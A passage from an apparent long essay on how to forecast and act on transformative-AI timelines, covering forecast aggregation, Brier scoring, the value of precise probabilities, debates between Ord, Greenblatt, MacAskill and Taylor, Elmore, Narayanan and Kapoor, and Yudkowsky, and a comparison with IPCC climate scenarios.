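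Others had made the same mistake, including Ryan Greenblatt, who Mowshowitz notes had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasters whose dates for transformative AI were decades apart had made similar, wrong predictions about the next few months. Someone who takes Ord's advice should therefore probably be less certain than a combination of the experts' forecasts would suggest, particularly about the near future.

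Even after the shift, the group's estimates left a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would not arrive before 2028, though these forecasters were among the most alarmed in the field. Mowshowitz warned against any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

### Combining forecasts

People who accept that they should listen to several experts need a way to combine their forecasts. Suppose three forecasters use the same definition of transformative AI and put the chance that it will arrive by 2030 at 60%, 25% and 5%. The simple average is 30%.

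An average hides disagreement. If three forecasters give probabilities of 5%, 25% and 60%, their average is 30%, the same as if all three had said 30%. The forecaster who said 60% may expect AI to speed up AI research, while the one who said 5% may think this feedback will be weak. An official who sees both forecasts and the reasons for them knows to investigate how strong the feedback is likely to be. The official couldn't learn this from the 30% average, which none of the three forecasters believes.

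The average also doesn't show how far new evidence should move the forecast. Suppose the three forecasters also predict whether AI will pass a difficult research test by the end of 2027, giving chances of 80%, 40% and 20%. If AI passes, the first forecaster deserves more weight. Multiplying each person's equal starting weight by the probability they gave to what happened, then rescaling, gives weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. The combined forecast for 2030 rises from 30% to 42%, even if nobody changes their own number. If AI fails the test, the same method lowers the forecast to 19%, whereas reweighting three people who had agreed on everything would leave their average unchanged in either case.

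The choice of averaging method alone can move the result by more than ten percentage points. If the first forecaster has the best record and counts double, the average is 37.5%. Forecasting researchers also average the logarithms of the odds, a method that Tetlock and colleagues recommend in a weighted form. It gives 23% for our three forecasters because forecasts close to 0% or 100% have more influence.

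The Good Judgment Project, a research team whose volunteers forecast world events, won a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency with a method that gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast further from 50%. That push makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence. If three detectives have separate clues and each is 70% sure of the same suspect, together they should be more than 70% sure. But if all three have the same clue, they should stay at 70%. People who forecast AI share so much of their evidence that pushing their average towards 0% or 100% would be risky.

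### Rewarding honest probabilities

We can also grade probabilities in a way that rewards honesty. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect the best score if they report what they believe. A common one is the Brier rule, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

A forecaster might believe there is a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2030. If they say 30%, their penalty is 0.49 if it arrives and 0.09 if it doesn't, so their expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If they say 50% to seem balanced, the penalty is 0.25 either way. If they say 0% to seem sensible, they have a 30% chance of a penalty of 1, so their expected penalty is 0.30.

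A forecaster who believes the probability of an event is *p* and states *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Forecasters can't change the first term, which comes from their uncertainty about the event. The second is zero only if they state the probability they believe.

Squaring the gap is essential. If the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, our forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 by saying 30% but only 0.30 by saying 0%, so they would do best to round their belief down to "no". Public debate often rewards the same rounding, because people remember who was "right" and forget how confident anyone was. This gives forecasters a reason to take sides even when they are unsure.

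The Brier rule also gives a reason to combine forecasts. If AI doesn't arrive by 2030, the forecasters who said 60%, 25% and 5% get an average penalty of 0.142, while their pooled forecast of 30% gets 0.09. If it does arrive, their average penalty is 0.542 and the pooled forecast gets 0.49. The pooled forecast does better than the average member in both cases. It never does better than the best member, but pooling is useful when nobody knows in advance who that will be.

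Scoring rules work only if someone eventually settles the question. "Transformative AI by 2030" may never get an agreed answer if people still dispute the definition in 2031. Forecasters also may not care about their Brier scores if transformative AI arrives and upends society. If so, a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% would care about the penalty only in the other 70% of cases, and could minimise it by saying 0%. Even a proper scoring rule would then reward them for understating the chance.

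Questions that settle sooner avoid much of this. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for finding such questions in the debate about AI risk. They asked experts to build simple networks of questions where earlier answers would change the probability of the final outcome. Forecasters could similarly predict next year's time horizons, the share of research tasks that agents complete, or whether AI companies keep accelerating, and receive a score within months.

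A good score on short-term questions shows that a forecaster understands the near-term trend, but not that they know how the trend relates to transformative AI. Two people can predict next year's benchmarks perfectly and still disagree about whether the final steps will take two years or twenty. Short-term questions are the best test available, but forecasters who score well on them still have to justify their arrival dates.

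Stated probabilities also let readers work out how much trust a forecaster should lose when a predicted date passes without transformative AI. Mowshowitz expects some people to call forecasters discredited if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, but thinks they should lose only some credibility. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gave a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 while the other gave 5%. If AI hasn't arrived by then, the reader's trust should shift from 50–50 to about 34–66 in favor of the second forecaster. If the first forecaster had said 99%, the reader's trust in them should fall to about 1%. Readers can't tell which case applies if the forecaster gave no probability.

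### What vague forecasts lose

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) open *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with this story, then test the common defence of such vague language that world politics is too complex for precise probabilities to mean anything.

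The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date and who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election. They calculated Brier scores for the original percentages, then rounded the percentages into broad categories and scored them again. With three categories, equivalent to low, medium and high confidence, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. With two, roughly equivalent to "we judge that it will" or "won't", every forecast became 25% or 75%.

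| Forecasters | Average increase in penalty with seven equal categories | With three | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding the forecasts made them less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The extra detail was therefore not just noise, since removing noise would have done no harm and might even have helped by restraining overconfident people. Practice and an hour of training in probability helped people give more useful detail, while education, numeracy and thinking style made little difference.

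Superforecasters' losses from rounding are huge in relative terms because their penalties are so small to begin with. If a superforecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 16.7%, the middle of the bottom third of the probability scale, raises the penalty to 0.028, which is about 70 times as large but still small.

Precision helped much less in the middle of the scale. Rounding to seven categories raised superforecasters' penalties by 86% for forecasts below 15%, but by only 7% for forecasts between 29% and 42%, and 2% for those near 50%. Many of the disputed probabilities about AI timelines fall in this middle range. Rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme numbers slightly improved their median score, a sign that some of them were overconfident. Someone forecasting AI timelines who has no track record and says 97% might do better with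 a vaguer answer.

It is doubtful how far these results apply to transformative AI. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that we can't draw conclusions from the data about forecasts several years ahead. Precision helped at every time horizon they examined, but even the longest was short compared with AI timelines. The volunteers could also learn from how their earlier forecasts turned out, since everyone included had made at least 25 in a year. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting when transformative AI will arrive.

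The study therefore gives good support for putting numbers on next year's AI milestones. For arrival by 2040, it mostly shifts the burden of argument to people who think detailed judgements about complex events are meaningless, because that common assumption turned out to be false where someone could check. Forecasters may be unable to tell a 30% chance of arrival by 2040 from a 35% chance, but it is much harder to believe that they can't tell 30% from 70%, and a phrase like "a fair chance" can cover both.

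### Probabilities for unique events

Some people think we can't meaningfully assign a probability to an event with no precedent, such as the arrival of transformative AI. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace this view to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, and note the reply that every event is unique in some way. No two elections have the same candidates and voters, but forecasters treat past elections as similar enough to learn from.

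In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman defends giving probabilities even when nobody agrees on which past cases are similar. Hickman worked for Metaculus, so she had a professional interest in forecasting. She was answering Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers. They were debating extinction risk, but much of her reply also applies to arrival dates.

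She first points out that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, had called a risk "negligible". Someone who uses that word must have some range of probabilities in mind, and readers will guess at it if the writer doesn't state it. A number lets readers see what the disagreement is.

Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, the sceptic would go up to one in a thousand, but the worried person only to 10.2%, because the sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and the worried person 80%. Stating the probabilities makes clear why the same event would shock one of them and barely affect the other.

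The probabilities also reveal that the sceptic's beliefs are inconsistent, which Hickman doesn't mention. A 1% chance of an attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance that an attack leads to catastrophe imply at least a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe. That is ten times the sceptic's overall estimate, so at least one of the three numbers has to change. If the sceptic had said only that catastrophe was "negligible" and that an attack would be "concerning", nobody could have found the mistake. Stating probabilities has this benefit even if nobody is well calibrated and the event never happens.

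Hickman also values probabilities because they can change as evidence arrives. Metaculus opened a question in December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The community's forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Over the same weeks, one outlet published an article saying that Russia probably wouldn't invade, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and another outlet ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". A reader would have had trouble telling from these statements how the danger was changing.

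Hickman chose this example after the fact, and one success is weak evidence of calibration. The question also resolved within three months and concerned troops that satellites could photograph. It is more like the questions in the Good Judgment Project than a forecast for 2040.

Hickman makes a more modest claim for events as uncertain as nuclear war. She cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting the 2024 US election using only the results of elections before 1804. He still thought it worth trying, because it makes people ask what would raise or lower the odds, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea. For AI, someone who writes down 30% for 2030 can then ask how that number would change if the acceleration at Anthropic stopped, or if a second company reported the same acceleration. The answers may be more useful than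 the 30%, and Hickman thinks that for policymakers the details of the distribution matter less than identifying the warning signs.

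## The case for taking a side

Most people can take only one job at a time, even if forecasters spread probability over a century. Some people who argue for acting on "short" timelines agree with Toby Ord that the date is very uncertain. In a reply to Ord's essay on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepted that a forecaster's probabilities should cover a wide range of years, but thought most people should still focus on short timelines.

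### Planning for one future

Planning for every possible date takes a lot of work, and a small organisation may do better by asking what it has to finish by the end of 2028. A near date also allows detailed planning. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the US president, the leading AI companies and the main technologies to be the same as today. By 2035, the collapse of an investment bubble may have eliminated today's leading companies, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may be above 10%. Someone preparing for 2028 can already name the companies and officials they need to persuade.

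*AI 2027* also works through a single future. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors hadn't found any good scenarios that followed events all the way through. Unlike a probability curve, a story requires its writers to decide who learns what and when.

But planning around one date can make reckless gambles look sensible. If AI were certain to arrive in 2028, a campaign group might reasonably spend all its money by then. If the chance is 30%, the same plan has a 70% chance of leaving it with no money when AI hasn't arrived.

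### The argument from leverage

Greenblatt's main argument is that leverage, the amount of good a given effort does, is higher if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have worked on making it safe and the danger will be greater. He also thinks it's easier to choose useful work for a world that has changed little, and that people reason better about the near future.

If there is a 25% chance that AI arrives soon, work that helps only in that case is the better choice if it would do more than three times as much good as work that helps only if AI arrives later. If the chance is 10%, it has to do more than nine times as much. Greenblatt put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He could therefore recommend preparing for full automation in the next two and a half years while thinking it would probably take longer.

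Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if AI takes longer than work aimed at long timelines would be if AI comes soon. A method for catching misbehaviour in today's models might still help in 2035, but a research programme that won't produce results until 2035 can't help if AI arrives in 2028. People can also start some of the slower projects later if AI turns out not to be close.

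AI companies can use the same reasoning to justify a race. A company that expects transformative AI soon and considers itself careful may decide to build it first, which would bring its arrival forward. Greenblatt claims that work based on short timelines usually does little harm if timelines turn out to be longer. This is more convincing for safety research than for work that makes AI more capable.

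Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, challenges the argument in another way. Preventing AI from taking over is worth more if the future that follows is good, so they estimated how good that future would be if AI fully automated AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Taylor multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps going well.

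| Probability that, after avoiding an AI takeover, the world... | 2027 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids a tiny group seizing almost all power | 76% | 80% |
| Avoids other catastrophes, such as a great war | 97% | 96% |
| Puts people with good enough values in charge | 57% | 65% |
| Avoids serious mistakes in developing and combining those values | 50% | 55% |
| All four | 21% | 27% |

By Taylor's numbers, preventing a takeover is worth about 30% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. By MacAskill's own numbers, it is worth about 54% more. So someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could reduce it there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. If they also thought the 2035 case was twice as likely, they would need a reduction of more than roughly 2.6 to 3.1 points.

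MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet the lower threshold. They are less sure about funders, because it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly, and suggest they focus on dates closer to 2035. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, they tentatively suggest 2045, because such work has lasting value only if humanity avoids a takeover, and they think that is more likely with more time to prepare.

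The note describes many of its inputs as guesses and says that its ranking could easily have been different on another day. It is more useful for showing that leverage depends on the kind of work than for choosing a year.

### Work that pays off late

Founding a research field, finishing a doctorate or rising through a government department can take many years to produce results. Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, now has more than 10,000 members. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now employs hundreds of people. Ord chose these examples because they succeeded, so they are little evidence of how often slow projects succeed, but they show how much such projects can achieve.

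Slow projects can also increase the resources available later. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after eight years. They add that outreach to students, support for politicians in junior offices and an AI safety community in China are worth more if transformative AI arrives later. Delaying this work until everyone knows that timelines are long would waste years in which it could have grown.

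The risk of being too late reduces these rewards, but on Ord's forecast his five-year book project still keeps 80% of its value. Even a project that produced no benefit until 2038 would keep half. Someone who gave AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years would halve the book's value, so the book would be worth writing only if, before that discount, it were at least twice as valuable as the best quick project.

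That is less demanding than it sounds, because Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time. He also takes into account that working now has an advantage, because AI safety will probably attract more people later.

Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Betting means acting as if transformative AI will come early and neglecting the possibility that it comes later. For example, if it has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, a community of 100 people might hedge by assigning 40 of them to that possibility, whereas assigning 95 would be betting.

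Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge much more than they do. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone past hedging, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything they are working on. Greenblatt's advice is for most of the available talent, so following it would still leave some people for slower work. Greenblatt and Ord disagree mainly about how many people should do that slower work.

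### The probability a decision needs

Consider a choice between two projects. Project A, perhaps a quick test of whether AI models can help with cyberattacks, produces 10 units of benefit if transformative AI arrives within three years and 2 if it doesn't. Project B, perhaps a training programme for new researchers, produces 0 and 6. If *p* is the probability of arrival within three years, the expected benefits are:

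- Project A: 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*
- Project B: 0*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 6*p*

A and B are equally good when 14*p* = 4, so *p* is 4/14, or about 29%. A is better above that probability and B below it.

With Ord's 10%, A is worth 2.8 and B is worth 5.4, so he should choose B. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, gave a 28% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive by January 2029, about three years later. With that figure, A is worth 4.24 and B is worth 4.32, so Kokotajlo would have had a very slight reason to choose B, the slower project.

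The choice between A and B depends on the probability that transformative AI arrives within three years, which readers can't infer from a forecaster's stance. A forecaster who gives a 35% chance of arrival within three years and a 55% chance that it takes more than a decade has long timelines, but should choose A. Someone who gives a 20% chance within three years and 60% within five has short timelines, but should choose B.

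People with different skills also have different thresholds, even if they agree completely about AI.

| Person | Project A: benefit if AI comes within three years, or later | Project B: the same | A is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the example | 10, 2 | 0, 6 | 29% |
| Security expert who can start tomorrow | 30, 2 | 0, 6 | 12% |
| Student halfway through a doctorate | 3, 1 | 0, 10 | 75% |

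If all three think the chance is 40%, the first two should choose A and the student should choose B. Advice to "act on short timelines" would be good for two of them and bad for the third.

The exact probability often matters less than you would think from arguments about timelines, because it can't change the choice when it is far from the threshold. In the original example, A is much better whether the chance is 60% or 80%. A commenter on the online post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argues similarly about whether to work on AI risk at all. The commenter thinks effective altruists overestimate how close AGI is, but that even a 10% chance is more than enough to justify their efforts. Someone choosing between AI and pandemics might still care whether the chance is 1% or 10%, because that could change which problem looks more urgent.

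Near the threshold, a small error in the probability can change the choice but does little harm. If the right probability is 25% and someone chooses A, they lose only half a unit. If it is 10% and they choose A because they had assumed 60%, they lose almost half of what B would have produced. People making such decisions therefore need a rough probability, and "short" is too vague to provide one.

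A funder may need even less precision, because it can support both projects. Suppose half the money buys 70% of each project's benefit, since the first few grants usually go to the best people. Splitting the budget equally produces 7 units if AI comes soon and 5.6 if it doesn't. This is better than funding only one project if the probability that AI comes soon is between about 5% and 55%. Hedging works better for a large funder than for a person who has to choose one job.

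### Elmore's case for acting now

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in 2025 that people spend far too much time on AI timelines. She thought it had been clear for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe was too high and too close. She wanted people to choose a plan that works on many timelines, such as campaigning for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI until it is safe to continue. She thought a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile.

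She had seen people abandon projects that would have peaked around 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. They seemed to think work counted only if they finished it before their median date for transformative AI. But a project can do good before it is complete, and AI may well arrive after that date.

We can add a third project to the earlier example to see when Elmore's advice works. Project C produces 5 units whenever AI arrives. It beats both A and B if the chance of arrival within three years is between about 17% and 37.5%, so anyone confident that the chance is in that range can ignore further forecasts. But A produces 6.8 units if the chance is 60%, and B produces 5.7 if it is 5%, so flexible plans reduce the need for a forecast without removing it.

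A campaign for a pause may also depend on timing more than Elmore allows. If AI arrives within a year, protests and lobbying may be too slow to change the law. If it takes 30 years, the campaign has to keep its supporters that long, even if the danger doesn't seem to be getting closer. "Too high and too close" is a rough forecast, though someone could accept it without choosing between 2028 and 2032.

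Elmore's claim that "we" know enough also applies mainly to people who already follow AI closely. Many officials and voters have never seen a good reason to expect powerful AI soon, and a careful forecast can give them one. Elmore replied that forecasts tend to cause panic and invite people to argue over details. She is probably right that another forecast adds little for her supporters, who already agree about what to do. A forecast is more useful to an official who has to decide whether to spend money on AI this year or in five years.

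### Claims people can test and rally around

People who take sides can also make claims that are easy to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario made many specific predictions, so they could measure AI's pace against it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that the measurable predictions were coming true at roughly 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

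Sceptics have made specific claims too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will not outperform most AI researchers or coders by the end of 2027. The 2025 post *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI* gives its forecast and date in the title. In the discussion below the post, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

One advantage of a flat prediction over a probability is that a single outcome can prove it wrong. If someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, neither outcome refutes them. But a flat prediction needs a date and a clear event to be testable. *My AI Predictions for 2027* includes the prediction that "nothing particularly scary happens", which people could argue about for years. "Short timelines" is even harder to test. Forecasters can also define events clearly and still give probabilities, as the same post could have done by listing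 one beside each event.

Campaigns need people to repeat their message, and a plain message is also easier to remember and pass on. But campaigns don't have to organise around a date. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, warned in a personal capacity of a "reasonable chance" that the world was six months from a disaster that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. He also called for a pause in AI development, according to thezvi. "Reasonable chance" is vague, but his supporters can campaign for a pause without agreeing that disaster is certain, or even likely.

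### The cost of camps

Once people identify with the "short" or "long" side, they can start to treat new evidence as a chance to win an argument. Ord complains that people pick winners and "rub it in" when the latest news favours their camp. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI taking over as a small world. In a group like that, someone who changes their mind may have to disagree publicly with friends and colleagues.

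Opponents can be just as quick to claim victory. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users when it came out in 2025. Lovely reports the responses of two of President Trump's advisers in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* (roughly, "Unshaken pessimists predict doom"), a Slovenian version of an *MIT Technology Review* article. David Sacks said the predictions of doom had been wrong, and Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI had effectively been disproved. But one disappointing model was weak evidence against forecasts that put most of the probability on later years. Many readers had accused Todd in 2025 of believing company hype, yet in October 2026 he found that even he had underestimated the pace of progress.

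Taking a public position doesn't have to make people update selectively. Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates later after publishing *AI 2027*, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. They subtitled their April post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", according to the AI Futures Project. But when they moved their dates later, Antena 3 ran a Romanian news story headlined *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (roughly, "the end is coming later"). Forecasters who expect that kind of coverage have a reason not to admit that they have changed their minds.

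A named date can also damage a whole community's reputation. The online essay *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that people focused on AI doom should seriously reconsider if the situation feels basically the same in 2028. A commenter objected that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. The essay's author hadn't realised this, having heard almost entirely from people worried about the next few years. The 2028 test would be fairer now for Lifland and colleagues, who all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress.

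In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, argues that talk of imminent AGI has already made governments eager to control unreliable systems and use them in war. He also fears that false alarms will lead people to ignore the warnings when AGI does arrive. It's hard to know how much of governments' interest came from such warnings, since the companies were promoting their products at the same time.

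The damage to reputation falls mainly on people who will still need their influence. Few people will care afterwards who predicted 2027 if AI does arrive then, but if it arrives in 2035, the people who named 2027 may have been losing credibility for eight years, just when governments need advice. Ord therefore advises people to be less willing to make claims that would discredit them if AI takes longer.

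### Acting on an assumption without asserting it

Most of these costs come from announcing a date. People can get most of the benefits of a working assumption by planning around a date without announcing it. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and decides to carry on as if it won't. A better mayor would prepare an evacuation. She wouldn't have to tell residents that the volcano was going to erupt, and she wouldn't have been wrong if it didn't erupt.

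*AI 2027* shows how easily people lose this distinction. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, told readers of Astral Codex Ten to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that he expected events to move more slowly, but the title gave only the year. Kokotajlo later said an alternative title, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better.

Plans can also allow for the assumption to be wrong. Mowshowitz wants plans short enough to work if AI arrives in 2027, with a fallback in case it comes later. A researcher might spend this year on tests that would be useful in 2027, but keep the contacts and savings needed to start a longer project in 2029.

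When people assert an assumption as a fact, they can mislead listeners who face different choices. Suppose the security expert in the table thinks there is a 30% chance of transformative AI within three years. Her threshold is 12%, so she is right to drop everything else, and she may tell a meeting that "timelines are short". If the student leaves his doctorate because of this, he has made a mistake by his own standards, because his threshold is 75%. If she had said "30%", he could have agreed with her and stayed.

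## The case for withholding a probability

A figure such as "30%" can guide a decision only if there is some reason to trust it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there is no such reason to trust the best-known estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, and that governments shouldn't act on them. Parts of their argument also apply to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, though usually with less force.

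### Where a probability can come from

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or a record of good judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from how often similar drivers have had accidents. The estimate depends on which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change it by only 20% or so. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

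A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has directly observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how much rarer the larger ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to destroy agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will handle it.

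The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%. The participants had months to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read their written reasons and found the same kind of speculation that anyone else might offer.

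A track record might show whose judgement to trust, but not for very rare events. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that the second never says less than 1%. The second forecaster's Brier score will be worse by an average of about 0.00003 on events with a true probability below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one event in 100 is that unlikely, so the average difference over all events is about 0.0000003. Luck affects scores far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better, even though the second could be calling a one-in-a-million risk 1%.

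They also argue that a government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, and that a guess reasonable people can reject isn't good enough. They don't object to forecasts in academic work or private decisions. For example, a student deciding whether to finish a doctorate can use a 30% estimate without having to convince anyone else.

### From extinction to dates

Forecasters of arrival dates have more to work with. METR's time horizons give them past data, though they still have to judge how far the trend must continue before transformative AI arrives. They also have rough theories, such as the AI Futures Model, but its inputs rest largely on judgement and its forecasts did not predict the recent speed-up, so it is far less reliable than the physics used to forecast asteroid impacts.

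Forecasters' judgement is much easier to check on dates than on extinction, because many of the disputed probabilities about dates are far from zero. Suppose a forecaster says 50% for events that happen 30% of the time. This adds 0.04 to their average Brier penalty, so over about 60 independent questions, someone who says 30% would have a 95% chance of scoring better. In practice it would take more than 60 questions, because AI milestones tend to arrive early or late together, but far fewer than a trillion. It would still be unclear whether skill at predicting next year's milestones carries over to transformative AI.

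Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting milestones is useful and that a good track record is evidence of skill, but they object to how the milestones are defined. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

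This problem applies fully to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Exam results are easy to score but don't show whether AI can replace workers. People may never agree on whether AI has transformed the world. The political argument applies only to some policies. A government needs a much better justification for banning a type of AI model than for hiring people who can test one, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves hold forecasts to a lower standard when the stakes are lower.

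### Yudkowsky's refusal to name a year

Eliezer Yudkowsky withholds numbers for a different reason. He thinks stating them might make his own thinking worse. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his 2021 attack on biological anchors, is partly a dialogue in which he is a character. When another character asks about his timelines, he calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He had avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared the numbers would be "stupider than my intuitions". He also worried that thinking about timelines was bad for people's mental health.

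Someone who has followed a field for decades may react sensibly to many small signs without being able to list them. If they have to give a number, they may choose one that sounds reasonable and then start to rely on it. Yudkowsky cites an observation from the 1980s that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about 30 years away because that sounds reasonable. The median in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report was about 2050, which was also 30 years away.

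He admits that his behaviour suggests a median well before 2050, and that anyone who makes plans is treating some futures as more likely than others. So he has something like a distribution, but he hasn't written it down. This may keep him from giving a bad number, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether his intuitions are accurate. The Good Judgment Project's data count somewhat against him, since its volunteers' exact numbers contained information. But those forecasts covered months rather than decades, and nobody could score the unspoken intuitions behind them.

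Yudkowsky advises having a general policy that needs no more than two years' warning. He thinks people often say an invention is 50 years away when it is two, or two years away when it is 50. His advice suits work that can start and finish quickly, but a new research field takes much longer to build, so someone has to start it before any warning comes. Deciding whether it is worth starting requires at least a rough idea of how likely AI is to arrive before the field produces anything.

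### The climate scenarios

Climate scientists had a similar dispute about whether to publish probabilities. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Six modelling groups produced them from different assumptions about population, income and technology. The scenarios formed four families, each based on a different story about how the world might develop.

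The IPCC didn't say how likely any of its emissions scenarios was. Its *Summary and Conclusions* states that there is no "best guess" scenario and warns readers not to build one by averaging. It also warns that emissions aren't more likely just because many scenarios give similar figures. Very different worlds can use similar amounts of energy. For example, a fast-growing population with modest incomes might use about as much as a smaller one that gets rich quickly. The writing team said it had no view on which scenarios were more probable, but early reactions to its drafts showed that individuals and interest groups did.

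The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature* in May 2001. Its summary says that to combat global warming "we must first assess just how likely it is to occur". He argued that if experts didn't provide probabilities, decision-makers would make up their own, without experts' methods for controlling bias.

If a reader treats the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely, the probability they give the A1 family will depend on how they count the scenarios rather than on any evidence about the future. If they give equal weight to the four families, A1 gets 25%. If they give equal weight to the six scenarios that the IPCC recommended as a minimum set, A1 gets 50%, because three of the six are versions of A1 that differ in their energy sources.

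Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Nebojsa Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios. He and Arnulf Grubler thought probabilities were much less suited to societies than to natural systems, which scientists can observe and test repeatedly. Emissions depend on what people decide to do, including how they respond to warnings about emissions.

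The contrast with natural science is smaller than it sounds. The IPCC's *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities* (2001) points out that scientists can't test a forecast of the whole climate without waiting for it to happen. Instead, they test parts of their models, for instance on volcanic eruptions and ancient climates, and then judge how much to trust the whole, so their probabilities are still degrees of belief. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI forecasters can also test parts of their arguments, such as whether time horizons keep doubling or how much AI speeds up research.

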